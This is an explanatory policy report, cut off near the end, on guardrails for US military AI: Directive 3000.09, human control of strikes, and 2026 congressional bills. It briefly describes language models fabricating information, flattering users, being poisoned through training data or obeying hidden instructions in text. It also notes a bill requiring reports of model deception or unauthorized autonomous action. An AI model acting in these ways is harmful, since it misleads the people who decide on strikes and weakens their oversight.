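# Guardrails on Military AI: Do They Keep Humans in Control, Build Trust or Slow Deployment?

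## What guardrails on military AI are, and which rules already exist

A guardrail on military AI is any limit on how armed forces build, test, buy or use a system that relies on artificial intelligence. It can be code that keeps a drone inside a marked area, an approval that an official must give before a weapon enters service, a clause in a software company's contract, or a law. Most of the public argument is about one limit, that a person should stay part of the decision to strike. Much of that argument is about the United States, where the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since 2025) has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012.

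People disagree about what such limits achieve. Supporters say they make weapons safer and better trusted without slowing armed forces' adoption of AI. Opponents say every extra check takes time, which gives an advantage to an enemy who skips the checks. A third group thinks the most popular guardrail, a human who approves each strike, gives far less control than it seems to. To judge these views, readers need to know how a strike happens, which steps use the software, and what the rules require today.

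### One strike, step by step

US officers commonly divide a strike into six steps, called the targeting cycle or "kill chain". In a hypothetical example, a truck carrying a rocket launcher is parked beside a barn in enemy territory.

1. **Find.** A surveillance drone films a wide stretch of farmland. No team of analysts could watch all the video, so software scans it and draws a box around one shape, with a label and a score: rocket launcher, 87 percent.
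2. **Fix.** Analysts work out exactly where the object is and what it is. Software may pull up a radar image or a radio signal from the same spot.
3. **Track.** The truck drives off. Someone, or some program, has to follow it so that the coordinates stay fresh and nobody confuses it with another truck.
4. **Target.** A commander decides whether to strike, when and with what. Staff estimate who else is near the truck, and a lawyer may advise. Software may rank this truck against thirty other candidates and suggest an aircraft that could reach it.
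5. **Engage.** A pilot releases a guided missile at the truck.
6. **Assess.** New images show whether the missile destroyed the launcher and whether it hurt anyone else.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide. In this example, it is used in nearly every step except the release of the missile, and the commander at step four can reject its recommendations.

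Instead of the missile, the commander could use an autonomous weapon system such as a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it detects a target and then dives into it. The commander launches it over the same farmland, set to attack any rocket launcher it detects in the next forty minutes. Every step from "find" to "engage" then happens on board. The commander has chosen an area, a period and a type of target, but nobody has looked at this truck or at the barn. With decision support, by contrast, a person picks or approves the individual target.

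The same image-recognition model could run in both systems, and a mistake at the first step can do damage in either. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that US forces in the war in Iran mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Whatever part AI played, none of the later steps caught the wrong label.

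### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers describe a person's role in controlling a weapon as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each engagement. A person on the loop supervises a weapon that can engage targets by itself, and can stop it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active.

The Pentagon uses different terms, which come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised weapons, which can engage targets without an operator's approval, though the operator can override them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons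 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" most closely to operator-supervised.

The match is only rough, partly because an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group as well as a single object. Under the directive, "a particular formation of enemy tanks" counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security discusses a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If the drones then hit something unlawfully, it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original formation as a target is responsible.

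Hardware alone also doesn't determine a weapon's category. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", since they can carry out a whole mission themselves. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends on the choice to let a weapon act alone as well as on its ability to do so. Some weapons do act alone. Israel's Harpy drone could search out and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a munition that reportedly can perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Other cases are disputed. Some analysts think the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to any operator, but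 its manufacturer rejects that account.

The Pentagon is considering a move along this scale. In April 2026 it approved a revision of US targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the document and whose story NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told the reporters that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That statement about current systems is compatible with the doctrine, whose new chapter is about the future.

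Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, an analyst sees "rocket launcher, 87 percent" and stops considering whether it might be a milk tanker. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An analyst with calibrated trust knows, for instance, that the software works well on open ground at noon but badly among farm buildings at dusk, and double-checks its output at dusk. Too little trust is also poor calibration, because an analyst who ignores a good system loses its benefit.

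### Four kinds of guardrail

It helps to sort guardrails by what does the limiting, because that largely determines who can remove them.

Technical guardrails are built into the machine. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The loitering munition over the farmland, for example, could have software that ends the attack run after forty minutes.

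Procedural guardrails are steps that people must take. The best-known American example is the senior review, in which three high-ranking officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the armed services develop them and again before they field them.

Contractual guardrails are limits that a company writes into the terms on which it sells its product. They became widely known through a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon but would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced AI systems are too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Association's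 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be running Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was over a use that may not have begun yet.

Legal guardrails are statutes and treaties. The law of war applies to every weapon, with or without AI. The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 contains a provision that LawAI, a legal research organisation, lists as the "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy". A defence secretary can rewrite a directive or renegotiate a contract, but only Congress can change a statute. This is one reason a Senate committee's draft would put some of the directive's testing rules into law.

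Some guardrails are only weakly binding. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated a memo with six tenets of "responsible AI", including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, later surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the station that the tenets are "not a department instruction", although the Pentagon has signalled that its teams should follow them.

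"Smart guardrails" is a loose label for limits that scale with the risk of a use and supposedly cause little delay, not a fifth kind of guardrail. The phrase has no settled definition and does not appear in Directive 3000.09. Calling a guardrail smart amounts to predicting that it will cause little delay, and someone still has to check that prediction.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive on 21 November 2012. Ten years later the Pentagon had to renew it, and by then, according to Lawfare, the text had caused confusion both inside and outside the Pentagon. Some leaders treated its review process as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons. The revision of 25 January 2023 was meant to clear this up. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the update, told Breaking Defense and other outlets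 that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the revision seemed designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal. These readings can both be true if officials had been treating the old text as a ban, since telling them it was not one would make deployment easier without changing the policy much.

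The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, from design to use in combat. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, or any autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

That last exemption matters for decision support. The directive covers target-finding software inside a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition includes functions such as cuing possible targets to an operator, but it apparently doesn't cover a separate program that ranks targets at headquarters, even if that ranking determines where the missiles go. Lawmakers seem to read the directive the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee wants it to cover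 mission planning as well, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a "big change".

#### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central standard is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "state transition matrix", but not this phrase, which is deliberately vague. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

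Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the words "in the loop" do not occur in the 2023 text. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a requirement that does not exist. The directive defines weapons that select and attack targets with no further human input and sets out who must approve them, which would be unnecessary if it banned them.

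The directive requires human judgment somewhere in the process, which can come well before the attack. A commander who sends the loitering munition over empty farmland for forty minutes has exercised judgment about place, time and type of target. The same order over a town would be much harder to call appropriate.

A weapon that attacks only targets chosen by an operator is exempt from the senior review, so a program manager in a hurry has a good reason to keep a human in the loop. US weapons might mostly work that way even though no rule requires it, which can make the mistaken belief in such a rule look true. Just Security says it knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

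Many states and campaigners want a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which the person understands the system, can intervene and is answerable for the result. American allies use a mixture of phrases. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, while British doctrine uses the term "meaningful human control" but achieves it through "context-appropriate human involvement". The British wording sounds stricter than the American wording, but it also relies on the word "appropriate".

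#### Testing

The testing duties cover more weapons than the senior review does, including semi-autonomous ones, however the Pentagon buys them. Engineers must verify hardware and software, and testers must then run trials, known as test and evaluation, to establish how the system performs and fails under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, for example by using jamming or decoys. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated and, for weapons with AI, confirm that the algorithms can be quickly reprogrammed on new data. After the first operational trials, later changes go through further testing to make sure they have not degraded a critical safety feature.

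The rules also give operators some protection. The controls must show clearly which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, report the system's status, and offer a clear way to switch functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained to use the system.

The directive imposes duties specific to AI but sets no pass mark, so NOTUS is half right in reporting that it does not contain specific testing protocols for AI. An under secretary is to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". In the glossary, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The directive does not specify how many wrong targets per hundred would be acceptable.

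#### The senior review

On top of testing comes the senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief. A working group that includes lawyers and testers supports them. The main things they verify are these:

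| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimizes the risk | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
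| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, warn against treating the checks on a weapon as one. The legal review assesses whether a force could use the weapon lawfully, test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do, and the senior review assesses whether it satisfies Pentagon policy. All three draw on much the same evidence, so poor testing weakens both reviews.

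Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment, not people, in order to defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number;
- operator-supervised weapons that do the same for remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which a jammer would do.

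The third exemption was new in 2023. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop. The three officials still review, roughly, weapons that attack people no operator has selected and weapons that search for something to destroy. The loitering munition over the farmland would need both approvals. A later version would also need them if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differed substantially from those the officials had approved.

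The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing section, so on paper a weapon without the three signatures must still be tested.

The review also requires officials to verify that a weapon's AI is consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan with 64 separate efforts. The GAO found 29 of them incomplete in April 2026, and the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Because the plan is unfinished, this check is weaker than the directive's language suggests.

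### Has the Pentagon issued the rewrite?

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The memorandum also required the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a new version. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 review as the one in force. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on the headquarters that is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together by October 2027. The memo she obtained has dates for guidance to the force, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. Her report does not mention a reissued directive.

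That is weak evidence, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. A new directive could exist without having been made public, or it could be late. For now, it is sensible to assume that the 2023 rules still apply, and any account of what the rewrite changes would be guesswork.

CSIS wants the Pentagon to use the update to classify the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system, which would cover much of the decision support that the current rules exclude. Just Security recommends smaller changes, mainly a tighter definition of "specific target group" and some indication of where AI agents that plan and carry out military tasks belong. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration will instead use the update to weaken safety protocols and human input.

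### Four claims that need separate evidence

Advocates of guardrails usually argue that they preserve human control, make systems safer, raise trust, and slow deployment only a little. Each of these claims could be true while the others are false.

Human control means that a person can change the outcome. The commander who must approve the strike on the truck has the formal power to reject it, but can use that power only with enough time, enough information besides the software's label, and real freedom to refuse. Evidence of control would be how often people in that position stop strikes they should stop.

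Safety is measured by results, mainly how often a system contributes to attacks on unintended targets. A human approver doesn't improve safety if they make the same mistakes as the software. A well-tested weapon with no approver could, in principle, make fewer mistakes than one with an approver.

People can trust a system too much. If soldiers rely on a system more because it passed a review, and the review was superficial, the guardrail has made automation bias worse. A guardrail should make people's trust match the system's reliability more closely.

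Guardrails can slow military AI in two different ways. A rule that a person must approve every engagement adds seconds or minutes in battle, when an incoming missile may leave no time to spare. A senior review delays a weapon's delivery to the troops but does not slow them once they are fighting. Evidence that one of these delays is small does not show that the other is.

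## The case for guardrails: what is proposed and why it is said to help

The Pentagon wrote most of the rules described so far, and it can rewrite them. In 2026 a group of lawmakers, mostly Democrats, tried to put limits on military AI into law. The Arms Control Association attributes their interest to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's 9 January order that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The obvious place for new limits was the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress treats as must-pass.

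### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting its version of the fiscal 2027 bill on 10 June. The provisions on autonomous weapons and AI, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, largely follow a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

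Neither phrase requires a person to approve each strike. Shortly before the committee met, NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that the bill might ban the Pentagon from firing autonomous systems to kill without human authorization. The committee's wording is looser. It mainly adds to the directive a list of features that a system must have. The loitering munition over the farmland shows what these features would mean in practice.

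Human operators must be able to supervise the system, so someone would have to watch where the drone is and what it is about to attack. Operators must also be able to intervene or terminate, so they need a command that calls the drone off if, for example, it targets a milk tanker. Fail-safe mechanisms must let a person take manual control.

All of this depends on a working radio link, which an enemy may jam minutes into the flight. Read literally, the requirements could rule out any weapon that keeps searching for targets after it loses contact, and that ability is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomy. The committee probably didn't intend that. The Arms Control Association describes the text as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons, and the text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The wording might allow a munition that aborts when it loses its link,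 but it might also allow one whose operator can veto an attack only while the link lasts. The second could still attack after losing contact, so a lot would depend on which of them Pentagon lawyers accepted.

The system must also give its controllers adequate monitoring data. A dot on a map would show the operator that the munition was still inside its area, but not whether it was diving at a launcher or a tanker. The operator would need video to see that, and probably the software's confidence score.

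The system must also log its target selection data and logic, so that investigators could later find out which image the software used and that it gave the truck a score of 87 percent. A log can help prevent another bad strike, though not the first, because it lets investigators tell a software fault from an old database entry or a careless officer. Recording the logic may be difficult, though. Engineers can easily store an image-recognition model's inputs, scores and thresholds, but those don't amount to a reason that a commander could read and judge.

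Systems must comply with the law of armed conflict, applicable treaties, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy, a requirement that mostly restates existing duties.

The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". In the same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress passes both the testing requirement and the cut, the office will have to test less thoroughly or take longer, and either would weaken the case for guardrails.

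The draft would also create a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses may be the most useful part, since they are likely to be more common than deaths. If an operator calls a munition off a milk tanker today, a neighbouring brigade using the same software may never hear about it. A repository would also begin to show how often people stop the strikes they ought to stop, a figure the debate currently lacks.

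The text's one absolute ban is on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The text does not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets.

A separate section, from Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". These skills matter for human control because an analyst who has not identified a vehicle by eye for three years is poorly prepared to overrule the software.

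Other parts of the bill promote the technology. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, the bill authorizes a new combatant command for autonomous systems and directs the Pentagon to set up a department-wide ecosystem for agentic AI, software that carries out tasks by itself. The committee evidently thinks that guardrails and rapid adoption can go together, though its vote doesn't show that they do.

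### The House text and the senators' own bills

The House bill is much less detailed, and three senators proposed their own rules. They are easiest to compare by working out what would happen to the loitering munition under each.

| Proposal | Could the Pentagon field the munition? | Who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | Yes, if it satisfies an updated directive | The Pentagon |
| Senate committee's text | Yes, after a senior review, if operators can supervise and stop it | Senior Pentagon officials |
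| Slotkin's bill | Yes, with "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | The defense secretary, who can waive the limit |
| Schiff's bill | Yes, after a senior review, but it may not pick new targets once it loses its link | Senior Pentagon officials |
| Gillibrand's bill | Not unless Congress approves it by name | Congress |

The House bill would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate text, but it is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports two other AI provisions: a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a "rapid deployment framework" meant to speed AI models through security authorization and onto Pentagon platforms. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found a similar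 pattern across the wider bills, with the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate at times more rigid. Under the House approach, any secretary could still rewrite the rules for the munition. Incident reporting probably has the best chance of any guardrail of surviving a compromise, because both chambers want some form of it.

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced her AI Guardrails Act in March. It covers autonomous killing, nuclear launch and spying on people in the United States. She told NOTUS its limits were "reasonable and not overly dictatorial". The defense secretary could waive the limit on autonomous weapons by showing "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*. Because the bill borrows the word "appropriate" from the directive without defining it, the secretary might rarely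 need the waiver.

#### Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. It is the most demanding of these proposals and covers decision-support software as well as weapons.

The bill creates a class of "high-consequence" uses, which includes AI that supports lethal targeting through "intelligence fusion or target recommendation". This would cover a headquarters program that ranks the truck against thirty other candidates, a kind of program that Directive 3000.09 apparently leaves out. Before such a program went into operational use, an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it had gone through realistic testing and a legal and policy review, and that the Pentagon had written down its known limits and the ways it fails. The official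 would also have to confirm that operators have training, a procedure for overriding the program and a fallback if it breaks, and that the program keeps logs and is monitored continuously.

The Pentagon would give the armed services committees 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category of use and tell them who is accountable for it. In extraordinary circumstances, it could give notice up to 48 hours after deployment. The committees could complain or hold a hearing, but the Pentagon would not need their permission.

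The accountable person must have "authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" the system. Because this includes "practical ability", the formal power to refuse would no longer be enough. The person must also know how the system fails and, as far as is technically feasible, have the information needed to understand its important outputs. These requirements are closer to meaningful human control than anything in the directive.

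The bill would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. It exempts almost the same weapons that are exempt from senior review today, including semi-autonomous ones, but it drops the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and adds one for intercepting surface-to-air missiles. The exemptions would matter far more under the bill because they would determine which weapons are legal, whereas today they determine only which ones need the three signatures required by the senior review.

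The loitering munition is not among the exceptions, so the secretary would have to petition Congress. The request must explain why a weapon with a human in the loop could not do the job, set limits of place, time and target, and include a legal opinion from the Pentagon's general counsel. It must also describe the safeguards against unintended escalation and the human judgment that remains. Congress would then have to enact a joint resolution naming the weapon and its missions. A member has 30 days to introduce the resolution, and a committee has 20 days before it loses control of the resolution. The Senate may debate it for at most ten hours, without amendments. The process would take about seven weeks if everyone used the time allowed and then voted at once, but the bill sets no similar limit on debate in the House, and either chamber can vote no. An approval expires after three years.

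The bill has a drafting problem that its opponents will surely notice. Even permitted weapons need a certificate from the secretary, which Congress must receive 30 days before fielding. Since the definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes "fire and forget" missiles, a lot of ordinary guided weaponry would need one. The certificate must state that the weapon has completed operational testing, yet the bill requires it before the Pentagon may develop the weapon, when there is nothing to test. The drafters presumably meant the certificate to come before fielding, but as written the clause would block weapons without making anyone safer.

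The bill would also require companies that supply the most advanced models to report theft of a model or tampering with it within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour such as deception or unauthorized autonomous action within seven days. The Pentagon would then have a week to tell Congress.

#### Schiff's bill and the argument over loopholes

Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* six days after Gillibrand's bill. It makes a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to the choice of target. If the radio link fails, an uncrewed weapon may not select and attack anything that an operator had not already selected. Over the farmland, jamming would therefore end the weapon's search for targets, which would protect the milk tanker but also give the enemy an easy way to protect its launchers.

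Schiff's bill would also require systems to tell operators about the quality and sufficiency of the data the systems rely on. If old data did lead US forces to strike the girls' school in Iran, this proposal addresses the fault most directly, because a person who approves a target from a ten-year-old database entry needs to know the entry's age.

People who favour limits disagree about whether these bills would bind anyone. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies military technology, asked Responsible Statecraft why Congress should pass a law that lets an under secretary such as Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and a strong advocate of military AI, sign off on targeting support. This is a fair criticism of Gillibrand's rules on decision support, because the approving official may well be the person who most wants the software. It doesn't apply to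 her ban on AI in nuclear launch and targeting, which senior officials can't waive, or to the autonomous weapons she would ban, where Congress decides.

John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict prefers that last arrangement to a waiver because Congress has to vote yes before the weapon goes ahead. He and Sarah Wilbanks later judged in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) that the Senate proposals still left important gaps in the protection of civilians. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thinks the exceptions in Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills are strict, but he conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress". González also asked what would happen to personnel who broke the rules, for whom Gillibrand's bill sets no penalty.

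### Where the defence bill stands

None of this is law. The House passed its bill on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, or by 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In the Senate, a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July in a 50 to 46 vote because it needed 60 votes. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, cited the president's military actions involving Iran and the size of the budget, rather than AI, as the obstacles.

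Democrats then won majorities in both chambers on 3 November. Greenberg Traurig reported that, as of 17 November, the Senate had not taken up its bill and committee staff were negotiating a compromise that the outgoing Congress might pass in its last weeks. If the president has not signed a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress starts again.

Jack Reed, who co-wrote the AI text, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, which would give him control of the first draft of next year's bill. He could let this year's bill die and wait for that one, but he would lose a text that Republicans have already accepted. The next bill covers fiscal 2028, and in the meantime a directive that the Pentagon can change would remain the main rule. A Democratic Congress would still need the signature of a president whose June executive order on AI rejected "overly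 burdensome regulation". In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published on 22 October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to use this year's bill.

### Why supporters think guardrails help

The supporters include an admiral, a former intelligence official, think-tank researchers and a former platoon leader, and they don't all defend the same limits. Their reasoning does fit together as a chain of four steps:

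1. Current AI has known limits.
2. Guardrails that take account of those limits reduce failures.
3. Systems that fail less often deserve more trust.
4. Armed forces use trusted systems more widely.

Few of them argue for all four, and it is possible to accept the first two and doubt the rest.

#### Known limits

Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, warns in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that large language models make things up and tend to agree with their users. An analyst who expects an enemy attack might receive mostly reports that support that expectation. An enemy can make matters worse by corrupting training data or hiding instructions in text that the model will read. It can also plant false information where the system will pick it up, without breaking into the system.

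ARI, an American advocacy group, focuses on how machine-learning software differs from older automated systems. Armed forces have used automated air defences such as Aegis and Patriot for decades, but those follow explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace which rule fired after an accident. A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples. ARI explains that a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston will do worse in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different, and may give no warning. So the software that labels the vehicle beside the barn "rocket launcher, 87 percent" could give a tanker the same label and score because its training pictures included no wet European farmyards.

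Engineers can work on that problem by adding more pictures, but Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, believes that some problems will remain no matter how much data is added. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), he describes a child crouching at a roadside who might be playing, hiding, hurt or burying a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer intent from context, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He limits the claim to close combat on the ground and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less clutter. If he is right, it would be a mistake to apply one rule to every weapon.

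Ramos's own experience complicates the case for human judgment, though. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, his snipers and machine-gunners reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts matched their reports. He authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos says that AI that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. The episode supports giving an accountable person better information, but it can't show that people make fewer mistakes than machines, since the mistake was a person's.

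#### Fewer failures

The limits of AI are a reason for guardrails only if guardrails catch the resulting errors. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, proposes catching them by testing models for particular missions. Testers would score a model statistically on a mission and accredit it for that use, and the Pentagon would stop certifying models as generally safe for government. A model might pass for sorting reports but fail for finding launchers near farm buildings. The former official argues that Directive 3000.09 already sets this standard and the Pentagon only has to apply it properly.

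The same article calls the supposed conflict between safety and performance a "false dichotomy", arguing that the best-performing AI is also the safest. This is plainly right for the truck and the tanker, because software that tells them apart more reliably helps a military destroy more launchers and kill fewer drivers. But better performance does not always make a model safer. A model with a better average score may make rarer but much worse mistakes, and a perfectly accurate model will still identify a lawful target when striking it would be foolish. Accrediting each use separately also adds work, because someone has to do another accreditation, which may be quick, whenever a unit finds a new use for the model.

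Scharre's best evidence that safeguards contain failures comes from cyber weapons. Stuxnet, a piece of malware aimed at Iranian centrifuges, escaped in 2010 and infected computers in 150 countries, but its designers had built in safeguards that kept it from causing collateral damage. The Russian worm NotPetya, released in 2017, had no such safeguards. It spread beyond its Ukrainian targets and did $10 billion of damage. The comparison shows that a technical limit can still work after a weapon's makers have lost control of it, as it would need to in a munition that has lost its radio link. But these are only two cases, neither involves a modern AI system, and the people behind NotPetya may simply have cared less about who got hurt.

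This argument supports limits built in beforehand more than it supports having a person approve each use. Scharre expects that humans "will not be able to effectively supervise everything AI is doing" and will have to trust it. If so, most of the protection has to come from testing and design. Supporters who quote him in favour of a human in the loop leave out this part of his argument.

ARI wants both kinds. Before winning a contract, companies would have to show how robust and explainable a system is and list its known failures on a standard form called a model card. ARI argues for doing this early because a basic change of design gets much harder once a weapon is in service, when units depend on it and suppliers defend it. It also proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with an exclusion for defences against fast attacks and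 a waiver for commanders.

A five-second pause adds little to a forty-minute flight, but it helps only if the operator can see the munition's sensor feed and respond in time, which requires a radio link. ARI itself calls jammed environments the strongest operational case for autonomy. Commanders would presumably use the waiver there, so the limit would not apply when the software was cut off from its operator.

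#### Warranted trust

Military supporters of guardrails tend to talk about confidence. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said that troops "have to be very careful" with AI, NOTUS reported. The software might identify possible targets, he said, but humans need confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". He was setting a condition for using the technology, not opposing it. A soldier who suspects that a munition may strike friendly vehicles has good reason not to use it.

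Scharre adds that trust is easier to keep than to win back. After the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, US forces effectively took it offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. A guardrail that prevents such an accident also keeps the system in use. This argument holds only if trust is calibrated, which requires that the system has become more reliable and that users can tell.

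Support for a human role also comes from inside the administration, which resists many of these limits. Vice President JD Vance told Air Force Academy graduates to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". He appealed to their professional pride and did not address whether human decision makers catch errors.

#### Wider use, and the support of allies

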